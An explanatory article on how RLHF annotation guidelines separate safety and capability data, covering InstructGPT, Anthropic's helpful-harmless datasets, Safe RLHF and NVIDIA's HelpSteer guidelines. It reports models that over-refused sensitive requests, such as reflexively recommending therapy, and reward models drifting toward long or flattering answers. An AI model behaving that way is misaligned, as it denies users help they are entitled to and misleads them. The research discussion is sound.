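# Annotation guidelines and review for safety and capability data in RLHF

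## What do annotators contribute to RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns only to predict the next word of a text, so it tends to continue a question instead of answering it. RLHF is one of several methods that turn such a model into an assistant. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

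The judgements in RLHF come from annotators, people whom a developer or its supplier pays to write, compare or label model responses. Papers also call them labelers, raters or crowdworkers. Annotators work from an annotation guideline, a set of written rules for what to judge and how to decide hard cases. Developers rely on annotators because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, Nathan Lambert adds that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one.

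The standard recipe dates from 2022, when OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for the project through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

### One prompt through the pipeline

Annotators first write demonstrations, which are good answers to prompts. In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Lambert uses the example of a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. An annotator might write that air scatters blue light more than red. Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to each successive word of the demonstration. It usually doesn't train the model to predict the words of the prompt, so the model learns to answer prompts rather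 than write them. InstructGPT's demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts. Annotators also wrote most of those prompts, because customers of the older GPT-3 models rarely sent plain instructions.

Next the fine-tuned model produces several answers to the same prompt, and an annotator decides which is better, which is called a preference comparison. In Lambert's example, one answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains it, while the other attributes the colour to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the first. The preferred answer only has to be better than the other, and both may be wrong. To get more comparisons from each prompt, Ouyang and colleagues showed annotators between four and nine answers at a time and asked for a full ranking. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Before ranking, the annotator also scored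 every answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice.

The comparisons, which covered about 33,000 prompts, were used to train a reward model. This is a language model whose last layer is replaced with one that outputs a single number, the reward, for any prompt and answer. Training raises the reward for answers annotators preferred and lowers it for those they rejected.

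Reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes a new answer about the sky, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the model towards answers that score higher. A penalty keeps the model close to its fine-tuned starting point, because the reward only approximates human judgement and optimising too hard against it produces answers that the reward model overrates. No annotator takes part in this step. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it had no human labels, so the guideline could influence the model here only through the reward model's score.

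After training, annotators also compared the models' answers. They preferred those of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Because InstructGPT had learned from these same annotators' preferences, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had produced none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which addresses the concern that the model had overfit to a few dozen individuals, though both groups came from the same vendors.

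Some later methods, the best known being direct preference optimisation (DPO), drop the separate reward model. They take gradient steps directly on the preference data, according to a chapter from the publisher Manning.

Since 2022, RLHF has become one part of a longer process called post-training, according to the RLHF Book. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. Models now write most demonstrations too. Lambert recalls in his lecture that about 10,000 good human-written examples could once produce a leading model. Large synthetic datasets now work best, he says, and developers need human writers mainly for new or unusual tasks, such as professional work in healthcare and law. For preference comparisons, some teams use AI feedback, meaning labels from a model that applies written rules, but Lambert describes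 the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models as unknown. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, still engages crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), according to its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

### What one label does to the reward model

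The link between an annotator's choice and the reward is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The sigmoid function converts any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Because only the difference matters, adding 10 to every score would not change the probability.

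Training minimises a loss, which measures how badly the model's prediction fitted the label. Here the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded label. Suppose the reward gap is 1 in favour of A, so the model predicts A with probability 0.73 and B with probability 0.27. If the recorded label is A, the loss is 0.31. If it is B, the loss is 1.31, whether the annotator chose B or chose A and hit the wrong button.

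| Reward gap in favour of A | Predicted probability of A | Loss if the label is A | Loss if the label is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The slope of the loss determines how strongly a label changes the reward model. It measures how much the loss would change if the gap between the two responses' scores changed slightly. The slope has size 1 − P for a label that agrees with the model and P for a label that contradicts it, where P is the probability the model assigns to the response it prefers. At a gap of 1 these sizes are 0.27 and 0.73, so a flipped label has nearly three times the effect of a correct one. At a gap of 3 it has about twenty times the effect. An error therefore does the most damage on easy cases, where the reward model was already fairly confident in the right answer.

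A few errors need not ruin the result. If many annotators judge the same pair and 73 per cent choose A, the pulls in the two directions cancel at a score gap of about 1, and the reward model settles there. Occasional random errors shrink the gap. If careful annotators would choose A 95 per cent of the time, and a tenth of all labels are flipped by accident, the recorded share falls to 86 per cent and the learned gap drops from about 2.9 to 1.8, but the reward model still ranks A first. Contrary labels are common in any case. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons.

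Errors that all lean the same way are worse because they don't cancel out. If annotators tend to favour longer answers, or ones that flatter the user's opinion, the formula treats that tendency as a preference, and reinforcement learning then optimises for it. Lambert mentions both biases, along with a tendency to judge an answer by its opening words, and says that developers often wouldn't think to cover such biases in the guideline.

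The formula also discards information. Annotators often record how strongly they prefer an answer, but training commonly reduces this to a win or loss. Meta added a term for preference strength when it trained Llama 2, then removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at scale. In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, Lambert makes the deeper criticism that real preferences shift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed and have many dimensions, yet are reduced to one number. He treats Bradley-Terry as a useful approximation, which seems right. But if annotators have to weigh accuracy against tone, or usefulness against risk, the guideline must explain how to do so before they choose, because the reward model is trained only on the final choice.

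### Capability data and safety data

Capability data are examples or comparisons that developers collect to make answers more helpful, correct or well written. The comparison of the two answers about the sky is one example. Safety data are examples, comparisons or labels that developers collect to teach a model how to handle harmful or sensitive requests, such as a question about making a weapon or a message from someone in distress.

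These definitions classify data by the purpose of its collection, though the content of an answer often fits both. Suppose a parent asks how much of a painkiller a small child may take, and the model gives the adult dose. An annotator judging correctness would see a factual error, and one judging safety would see an answer that could injure a child. The same overlap appears in InstructGPT's final evaluation, for which Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to look for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Their instructions listed false statements about the world under truthfulness and "bad real-world advice" under harmlessness, so a wrong dose breaks both rules. The instructions also covered medical advice specifically, as a high-stakes domain where greater helpfulness should not make up for even a slight loss of truth or safety.

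Another reason harm is hard to judge from an answer alone is that it depends on how the text is used. Insults from a customer-service chatbot are harmful, but a researcher may need them to train a filter for abusive language. Early in the InstructGPT project, annotators had to mark whether an output was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how outputs would be used. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether an output contained sexual or violent content or denigrated a protected group.

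Ordinary use also supplies little material for safety training. Annotators marked 6.9 per cent of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model as containing sensitive content, and only 0.9 per cent of the prompts for demonstrations. A developer that wants many examples of dangerous requests has to seek them out.

### Who does the work

The guideline author decides what counts as a good answer. For InstructGPT, this was the research team, who wrote detailed instructions for each task, amended them when they proved confusing or inconsistent, and answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room. In commercial projects, a data vendor recruits and manages the annotators for the developer. According to Lambert, the developer and vendor first sign a contract and then agree on the instructions, which are intricate and cover many corner cases and priorities.

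The vendor delivers the labels in weekly batches. Lambert gives the example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000 over six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and the developer can expect to throw out a larger share of those batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. The guideline is therefore rarely finished when the work begins, and labels from the first and last weeks may follow somewhat different rules.

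Annotators apply the rules to each case. A reviewer checks the finished work and sends back or corrects labels that break them. An adjudicator decides the label when annotators disagree with each other or with a reviewer. One person may hold several of these jobs. The InstructGPT researchers wrote the rules and labelled a set of examples themselves, then compared the labels of applicants for the annotation work with their own.

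The person who wrote the prompt is usually not part of this chain, so annotators have to guess what that person wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues warned that they could guess wrong. Annotators who write their own prompts don't have to guess, but they may reward a model for agreeing with them. Lambert reports that John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers, asked whether the same person should write a prompt and judge the answers, given this risk.

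### What is public

Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He writes that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released all of its human preference data together with its collection methods. Part of the reason is that vendors' default terms often forbid buyers to publish the data. The largest recent human preference datasets that accompany a model are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference.

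Large developers disclose little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they reveal, including one indicator on the instructions they give to data workers. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the most opaque subjects. The 2025 edition changed many of the indicators and added companies, so the fall is not a reliable measure of growing secrecy, but the 2025 average is low regardless.

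Anthropic is a fair example of what a reader can learn from official documents. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, lists human annotation among the ways the company acquires data. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 has one paragraph on crowd workers, which covers the kinds of work they do and the company's standards for pay and wellbeing, but not the rules they apply.

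European law has not filled the gap. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that this duty exists mainly to help people exercise their rights, especially in copyright and data protection. A company can fill in the official template without mentioning annotation. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among its types of text, but does not include who expressed the preferences or under what guideline.

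Outsiders therefore piece the guidelines together from research papers, from the few datasets whose makers published their instructions, and from leaked contractor documents. Lambert still points readers to the instructions OpenAI released for InstructGPT in 2022 as an example.

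## Why are safety and capability labels collected separately?

A developer could collect safety and capability judgements together by asking annotators which of two answers is better overall. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT in 2022, and its researchers had to decide what "better" means when the more useful answer is also the more harmful one. They used opposite rules for the training labels and the final evaluation.

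### InstructGPT's reversed priorities

Suppose a user asks how to pick the lock on a neighbour's door. One answer gives working steps, and the other declines and points out that breaking in is a crime. InstructGPT's annotators judged answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and for this pair helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

For the training labels, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they reversed this priority. The evaluation instructions in the paper's appendix read: "For most tasks, being harmless and truthful is more important than being helpful." Annotators comparing the same two answers would therefore prefer the lock-picking steps in training and the other answer in evaluation. The appendix gives the order of priority in the training instructions but not their wording.

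Annotators had to make an exception to the evaluation rule and rate an answer higher if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and outside high-stakes domains such as loan applications, therapy, medicine and law. If two answers were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, annotators gave the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the people affected by the task. If they couldn't tell which that was, they marked a tie. These judgments require annotators to consider the whole answer and weigh the size of a benefit against the size of a harm.

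Ouyang and colleagues prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness in the evaluation because, they wrote, this was "what we really care about". They did not do so in training because they would have had to decide when the model should refuse, and they saw two difficulties. Some applications can tolerate more risk than others, so what a model refuses should probably be adjustable after training. A model that learns to refuse may also over-generalise and turn down innocent requests, known as over-refusal.

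InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when the result could do harm. When the researchers asked for respectful text, it produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when they asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. One would expect this from labels that put helpfulness first, but OpenAI did not train a second model on the opposite priority to confirm the cause.

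An overall preference shows which response an annotator preferred, but not how they weighed the criteria against each other. If OpenAI had wanted to reverse the priority in training as well, it would have needed new rankings wherever the criteria conflicted. Annotators also answered yes-or-no questions, for example about violent content, and their answers could have helped OpenAI find some of those cases but not decide which response should rank higher.

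### Anthropic's two datasets

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected helpfulness and harmlessness labels in separate tasks. In both, annotators chatted with a model that offered two responses at every turn, and the conversation continued from the one they picked. In the helpfulness task, annotators asked for help with anything that could be done in text and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, they did red-teaming (adversarial testing) and might, for instance, ask the model to help plan a bank robbery. They picked the more harmful response, and training treated the other one as better.

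Bai and colleagues gave annotators few rules for either the helpfulness or the harmfulness task. They let annotators use their own sense of "helpful" and "harmful", hoping that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more closely checked one. Annotators saw short instructions in a pop-up window, and the helpfulness task also had a longer page with examples. Bai and colleagues told annotators that "lying isn't helpful", and discussed difficult cases with their regular annotators on Slack. Because the two tasks were separate, annotators didn't have to weigh usefulness against harm, so the instructions didn't need a rule for doing so.

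The project produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-team comparisons. The first batch was split almost evenly between the two types. Annotators collected the last batch using models already trained with RLHF, and it had 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-team ones.

In early versions of the red-team task, annotators tried to provoke harmful responses and then had to pick the least harmful one. Some found this confusing and made errors. Picking the most harmful response instead matched what they were already trying to do, and it let the researchers see how far a model could be pushed towards harmful responses.

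The drawback was that every choice made the conversation worse. Bai and colleagues concluded that, after the first turn, the data never showed what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request would look like. A model could learn from the data only what to avoid, and it could avoid that by simply refusing. Earlier in the project, many of their models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers attributed this to training too much for harmlessness, which is easy to learn if "I can't answer that" earns a high score, and too little for helpfulness. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly solved the problem.

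They also measured how far the two kinds of label conflict by training reward models on mixtures of 42,000 comparisons, ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10 per cent. A reward model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so a score well below that means the model had learned to prefer the worse response to those prompts. After training on helpfulness data alone, for example, a reward model would tend to score the lock-picking steps above the refusal.

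Mixing the two kinds of data largely solved this problem, because a single reward model could learn both helpfulness and harmlessness. Larger models were also less sensitive to the proportions of the mix. When the researchers gave harmlessness errors ten times their normal weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5 per cent in one with 52 billion. Anthropic therefore did not need a separate reward model for each kind of label, even though it collected them separately.

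The worse-than-chance result probably overstates the conflict in everyday use. Red-teamers sought out requests where helping does harm, and the two datasets differed in their prompts and in the question annotators answered. Mixing two kinds of data also doesn't always create a conflict. When Bai and colleagues combined their comparisons with another set about summary quality, large reward models did as well on each set as models trained on that set alone.

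### The Safe RLHF experiment

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University collected separate helpfulness and harmlessness judgments on the same prompts. Annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compared responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, treating these as independent questions. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The response that answers in full is preferred for helpfulness, and the one that refuses is preferred for harmlessness.

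The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a second model, which they called a cost model, on the harmlessness rankings and the safe-or-unsafe labels. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit, automatically adjusting the weight on cost during training.

To test whether the separation helped, the researchers collected a single overall preference for each pair of responses from their first round of training. Annotators agreed with one another on 61.65 per cent of these overall judgements, compared with 69.00 per cent of helpfulness judgements and 66.53 per cent of safety judgements when the questions were separate. The researchers also checked a 10 per cent sample of the labels. They approved at least 90 per cent of those collected with separate questions and less than 80 per cent of those collected with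 the overall one.

Dai and colleagues then used the overall preferences to train Alpaca-7B, the small open model they had started from, with ordinary RLHF. With GPT-4 as the judge, the trained model was notably more helpful than the original. Its harmfulness also fell, but much less than that of the model trained with Safe RLHF.

The agreement figures are the better evidence for asking separate questions, because the responses were the same and, according to Dai and colleagues, only the form of the preference changed. But they are raw percentages without error margins. The prompts in that round also came mainly from public safety datasets, where usefulness and harm conflict unusually often, so the gap might well be smaller on ordinary requests. The approval figures are weaker evidence because, under the project's normal procedure, the researchers accepted a batch only if they agreed with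 at least 90 per cent of the sample. The higher figure therefore partly reflects which batches they kept.

Annotators also disagree often when the questions are separate. If agreement on helpfulness were independent of agreement on safety, two annotators would agree on both only about 46 per cent of the time. Each question is easier than a single overall question, but someone still has to combine the answers.

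The comparison between the two trained models can't isolate the effect of the separate labels, because Safe RLHF also had the safe-or-unsafe labels, a second model and the self-adjusting weight. Another experiment in the paper suggests that the weight mattered a good deal. Dai and colleagues kept the separate reward and cost models but combined their scores at a fixed ratio. They tried seven ratios, and none did as well as the full method. A cleaner test would train both models with the same algorithm and derive the overall label from the separate ones by a fixed rule.

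Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of responses to the evaluation prompts that annotators judged harmful fell from 53 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. The model trained on overall preferences had only one round of data, so this drop doesn't establish whether collecting separate labels helped.

### Do the reasons for separation hold up?

One reason to separate the labels is that the criteria conflict. Annotators who have to weigh usefulness against risk will each do so differently, and a reward model trained on their choices learns some average of their views. Asking about each criterion separately removes this source of disagreement, which is consistent with the higher agreement in the Safe RLHF experiment.

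Criteria within capability data also conflict, so conflict alone doesn't explain why developers separate safety labels from capability labels. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic counted honesty as part of helpfulness. They tested a reward model on two human-written answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. In one, the writer admitted not knowing. The other was fluent but gave wrong figures for the electoral college, and the reward model scored it much higher. The researchers did not collect a third dataset for honesty, because they expected techniques other than human feedback to work better.

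Separating the labels can also feel unnatural to annotators, who may have to rank the more detailed of two guides to serial killing as the more helpful response. When Dai and colleagues first consulted their annotation team, they found that annotators might struggle with "artificially decoupled" criteria. Even with separate questions, the researchers had to write a detailed guide just to explain the difference between the two rankings.

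A better reason to collect the labels separately is that the dangerous requests developers have to seek out differ visibly from everyday ones. Bai and colleagues trained a detector only on helpfulness prompts and used it to measure how unusual a new prompt was by comparison. Given an unseen helpfulness prompt and an unseen red-team prompt, it scored the red-team prompt as more unusual about 85 per cent of the time. A detector of this kind reached about 94 per cent after the researchers gave it ten harmful examples.

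That difference also creates a risk. If harmful and harmless prompts are easy to tell apart, a reward model can learn to sort prompts first and then apply a different rule to each group. Bai and colleagues suggested that their model might be doing this. A model that sorts by wording could rightly refuse a burglar's question about locks, but it could also refuse somebody locked out of their own flat who asks nearly the same thing. The second question is a borderline prompt, one that looks harmful but may be legitimate. The Safe RLHF design offers some protection, because annotators answered both questions about every pair of responses, even when the prompt had nothing to do with safety. Harmful prompts are scarce enough to justify searching for them separately, but developers can still ask annotators about both qualities once they have found them.

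Developers may also want different people for the two jobs. Judging code takes a programmer, while judging a threat or slur may take knowledge of a particular community. But in these three projects, expertise didn't determine who did what. OpenAI screened its annotators for their ability to spot sensitive content, then had the same team judge everything. The Safe RLHF annotators ranked both helpfulness and harmlessness. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues gave high-priority tasks to about 30 regular annotators and most of the red-teaming to a larger pool who worked less regularly.

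Dividing the work by expertise can leave harmful responses unflagged. A safety annotator may miss a wrong painkiller dose, while a doctor on a capability team would notice it but might not have been told to treat it as a safety problem. Separate teams need some way to pass such cases to each other.

Protecting annotators is a stronger reason to divide the work, and it holds even if the labels are no better. Red-teaming exposes people to disturbing material, and making it a separate task lets them know what they are agreeing to. Anthropic warned its annotators about upsetting content and often invited them to stop and switch to the helpfulness task. Annotators who get dangerous and ordinary prompts in one queue don't have that choice.

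The last reason is that separate labels let a developer change the balance between safety and capability without paying for new labels, as Anthropic did when its models became too cautious. OpenAI wants refusals to be adjustable, which would also help because one product may need a stricter balance than another. But developers only need to record the two judgements separately to have this control, and they can do that in a single session with one group of annotators, as the Safe RLHF team did.

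### The user still gets one answer

The most serious objection to separation is that users receive a single reply, which has to balance helpfulness and safety. Separation moves that decision from annotators, who can read the whole case, to developers, who make it for all cases at once by choosing a number. At Anthropic, the number was the share of helpfulness prompts in training. In Safe RLHF, it was the limit on average cost, which Dai and colleagues made stricter after the first round. Annotators' labels didn't determine what either number should be.

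Choosing the number is hard partly because the two scores have no common unit. A gap in Bradley-Terry scores reflects how reliably annotators prefer one response, not how much the difference matters. Glaring spelling mistakes may produce a large gap because almost everyone will prefer an answer without them, while a dangerous error may produce a small gap if half the annotators miss it. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that there was "no good reason" to use the raw score as the reward, and expected that punishing bad behaviour more heavily might work better. Overall preferences have the same problem of scale, but the annotator has at least already weighed the error against the benefit in each pair.

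Separate labels let the developer see and change the balance between safety and capability. When annotators give overall preferences, the trade-off is spread over thousands of individual choices, and different people may have made it differently. The developer can't easily tell how much weight each quality received. A written limit or ratio is crude, but colleagues can argue about it and test the results. However, a bad choice affects every answer. In the fixed-ratio experiments, Dai and colleagues found that ratios at either extreme improved one quality but worsened the other.

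The two approaches can be combined. Annotators could judge helpfulness and safety separately on the same responses, then give an overall preference under a written rule, such as the exception in OpenAI's evaluation instructions. This would cost more per pair but would show how annotators make the trade-off. Anthropic's researchers later recommended something close to this for harmful requests. After collecting red-team data, they planned to have annotators pick the best response instead of the most harmful one, so that a model could learn to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. They called such a model a "hostage negotiator". An annotator comparing two such replies has to judge how useful each one is as well as how safe, even though the prompts still come from a separate search.

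## What do capability guidelines ask annotators to judge?

Even when annotators label helpfulness separately, someone has to decide what makes an answer helpful. In 2022 Anthropic left this mostly to its annotators. NVIDIA instead wrote long guidelines for HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two open datasets of model responses with human ratings. It published the guidelines as appendices to its research papers, so they are much better evidence of what annotators were asked to judge than a company's summary of its own rules.

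### Scoring each answer

In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 US-based annotators scored responses from 0 to 4 on each of five attributes. The guideline defines every point on each scale.

| Attribute | A score of 0 | A score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Completely misses what the user wanted | Fully matches the spirit of the request |
| Correctness | Entirely wrong or irrelevant | Accurate, with nothing necessary missing |
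| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout |
| Complexity | Simple enough for children | Written in an expert's technical language |
| Verbosity | As short as it can be | Very long or detailed for what the prompt asked |

Helpfulness is the overall rating. Complexity and verbosity only describe a response, so a 4 is no better than a 0. On the correctness scale, an answer with a small omission can still score 3, but one with a minor invented fact drops to 2. Annotators also ticked boxes for specific faults, such as missing key information, and recorded how confident they were in the correctness score. If they couldn't verify a key claim, they were supposed to mark themselves as unsure.

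One of the guideline's worked examples pairs a paragraph about a pop song with the question "Does the paragraph you just read above contain any religious comments, Yes or No?" The response "No" scores 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence saying that there are no religious comments scores 3, although both get full marks for correctness. The scores in another example are harder to derive from the definitions. A user asks how to prevent and treat eczema, and the model replies that the user's body and soul may be tainted. This reply scores 0 for correctness but 1 for helpfulness, which means "still usable and helpful in a small way", perhaps because it includes advice on hygiene.

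At least three annotators scored each response, and two more scored it if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. During the project, NVIDIA and its vendor, Scale AI, had to clarify cases the rules left open, such as how to score helpfulness when the prompt is unclear.

The five scores partly overlap. Correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match, while verbosity and helpfulness had a correlation of only 0.06. Wang and colleagues suggest that, because almost every response was coherent, the helpfulness scores depended mostly on factual accuracy. In a follow-up, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on all five scores and another on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness model did slightly better on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two responses, with 93.0 per cent against 92.4.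 Collecting the other four scores may still be worthwhile if it makes annotators think harder about helpfulness, but the experiment didn't test this.

### From scores to a preference

Two responses can get the same score even when annotators prefer one of them. After scoring the two HelpSteer2 responses to a prompt, annotators also compared them directly, and NVIDIA released these comparisons later with the follow-up paper. Annotators rated one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or marked both as invalid if they were too bad to compare. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5 per cent of the time.

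Annotators could not declare a tie, because Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage neutral answers and make people look for small differences. When the researchers averaged the annotators' choices, about 22 per cent of pairs still showed no preference, and they left those pairs out of training.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the guideline and changed the score range to 1–5. It also ranked the attributes by how much each should affect the comparison. Helpfulness comes first, then correctness, then coherence. Length and complexity should normally have no direct effect, but annotators may use them to break ties.

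Annotators should weigh the total impact of the errors instead of counting them. In the guideline's example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other names England but gets both details right. The first is better despite having more errors, because the user mainly wanted to know the winner.

The strength of the preference should follow the gap in helpfulness scores. A gap of up to one point means "slightly better", one to two points means "better", and two or more means "much better". These ranges overlap, so annotators who give identical scores can still record different strengths. Annotators who consider two responses tied should slightly prefer the shorter one. This counters the bias towards long answers that Lambert describes, but it also teaches the reward model a small preference for brevity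 that may not reflect what users want.

Annotators had to justify their choices in writing. They wrote 50 to 250 words on the helpfulness of each response, without mentioning the other response, and 10 to 50 words comparing the two. The rules banned vague statements, lists and phrases such as "I think that", and set the wording of each opening sentence.

The justifications give some idea of whether annotators followed the ranking. About half contain words related to correctness, but 31 per cent contain words about length or detail, which should rarely decide a comparison. Some of those words, such as "thorough", may refer to completeness. The justifications have been less useful for training. In the HelpSteer2 follow-up, a model trained to write out the justification before naming the winner scored 88.1 per cent on RewardBench, while one trained only to name the winner scored 90.0 per cent.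 A reviewer can still use a justification to check whether an annotator misread the prompt.

### Two annotators and a boiled egg

Suppose a user asks, "How long should I boil an egg for a runny yolk? Just give me one number." Response 1 is "Six minutes." Response 2 is "Six to seven minutes for a large egg from the fridge. Lower it into boiling water, then cool it under the tap so it stops cooking." Two careful annotators, Asha and Tom, might score them like this under the HelpSteer3 guideline.

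| Attribute | Asha, Response 1 | Asha, Response 2 | Tom, Response 1 | Tom, Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Coherence | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Complexity | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Verbosity | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Helpfulness | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Asha and Tom both notice that Response 2 doesn't follow the request for one number. Asha thinks Response 1 does exactly what the user asked. Tom thinks Response 1 leaves out key information, because six minutes will give a different yolk if the egg starts in cold water. Asha rates Response 1 slightly better, and Tom rates Response 2 slightly better.

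Asha has the stronger case because the guideline tells annotators to look at instruction following and factual accuracy first, and it lists instruction following before accuracy. But the guideline also defines a perfectly helpful response as one that matches the spirit of the request, and Tom can reasonably say the user wants a runny yolk.

NVIDIA records "slightly better" as −1 when it favours Response 1 and +1 when it favours Response 2. If a third annotator agrees with Tom, the average is about 0.33, which rounds to 0. NVIDIA included such pairs in the released dataset but did not train its reward models on them. Asha could have chosen "better" instead, because her gap of one point fits both labels. Her score would then be −2, three points away from the others, and NVIDIA would have removed the pair from the dataset. Either way, the reward model would not be trained on this pair, even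 though the annotators disagreed reasonably about what the user wanted.

### What annotators check and what they skip

The HelpSteer3 researchers encouraged annotators to check facts with a search engine but did not require it. The sources had to be public and free to read. The researchers prohibited AI tools, and the vendors took steps to prevent their use. Otherwise, some of the human labels might have been a chatbot's opinion. The guideline for human annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that combined human and AI labels, also covered the use of language models and web search.

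Guidelines need a cut-off date for judging facts that change. HelpSteer3 set this date at the end of July 2024, and annotators skipped any prompt that required later knowledge. They lowered the correctness score of a response that was out of date by then, unless the response gave the date of its information. For example, "Spain has won the tournament three times" would lose points unless it included "as of July 2021", because Spain won a fourth title in July 2024.

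Annotators also had to skip prompts they couldn't judge fairly. In HelpSteer2 these included prompts with personal information, prompts that needed coding skills or fluency in another language, and questions about the assistant itself. HelpSteer3 added requests for long passages of copyrighted text and requests the models couldn't fulfil, such as summarising a web page they couldn't open.

HelpSteer2 annotators gave each response a pass or fail for safety, and failed it for hate speech, promoting illegal acts, stereotypes or even a single curse word. HelpSteer3 had no safety score. The researchers filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses beforehand, and annotators skipped any that remained, whatever the user's intent. Unsafe prompts included a novelist asking how a character could build a makeshift bomb, and a request for a dialogue in which a patient who self-harms seeks help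 from a psychologist.

HelpSteer3 also excluded requests for medical, legal, financial and insurance advice. The rule would probably exclude both the eczema question from the HelpSteer2 guideline and the parent's question about a painkiller dose. Skipping these prompts keeps the capability data simple, but a developer who needs judgements on such questions, where accuracy is especially important, has to collect them elsewhere.

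### Specialist annotators

HelpSteer2 left out code and foreign languages because its annotators weren't expected to know them. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA recruited more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions and divided them into specialist pools. Science and mathematics prompts went to people with a relevant degree, code to people who had worked in software engineering, and prompts in 13 languages to fluent speakers. Three to five people judged each pair, as in the earlier comparisons.

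The specialists had extra rules. Programmers checked whether code had enough comments and followed an established style. Language annotators marked down responses in the wrong language according to how much they would inconvenience the user. An English answer to a Chinese prompt lost two points, on the assumption that users also read English, while a Japanese answer lost four.

Annotators from different vendors also seem to have used the scale differently. Scale AI's annotators, who handled everything except the multilingual prompts, most often rated one response "better". Translated's annotators, who handled the multilingual prompts, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, with less difference between the responses.

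### Meta's edited responses

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's annotators chose the better of two responses and graded their preference on four levels, from marginally to significantly better. Meta trained only on pairs in the top two levels and discarded those with similar responses.

Annotators could then edit the response they had chosen to improve it, so some prompts had three responses, ranked edited, chosen, then rejected. Editing helps when both original responses are poor, because the comparison alone would not include a good answer. But it takes more skill, since annotators have to fix faults as well as notice them.

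Discarding close pairs removes more of the data as models improve. *Llama 2* (2023) describes over a million comparisons that Meta collected for its previous model. The share of pairs with nearly equal responses rose sharply over 14 weekly batches.

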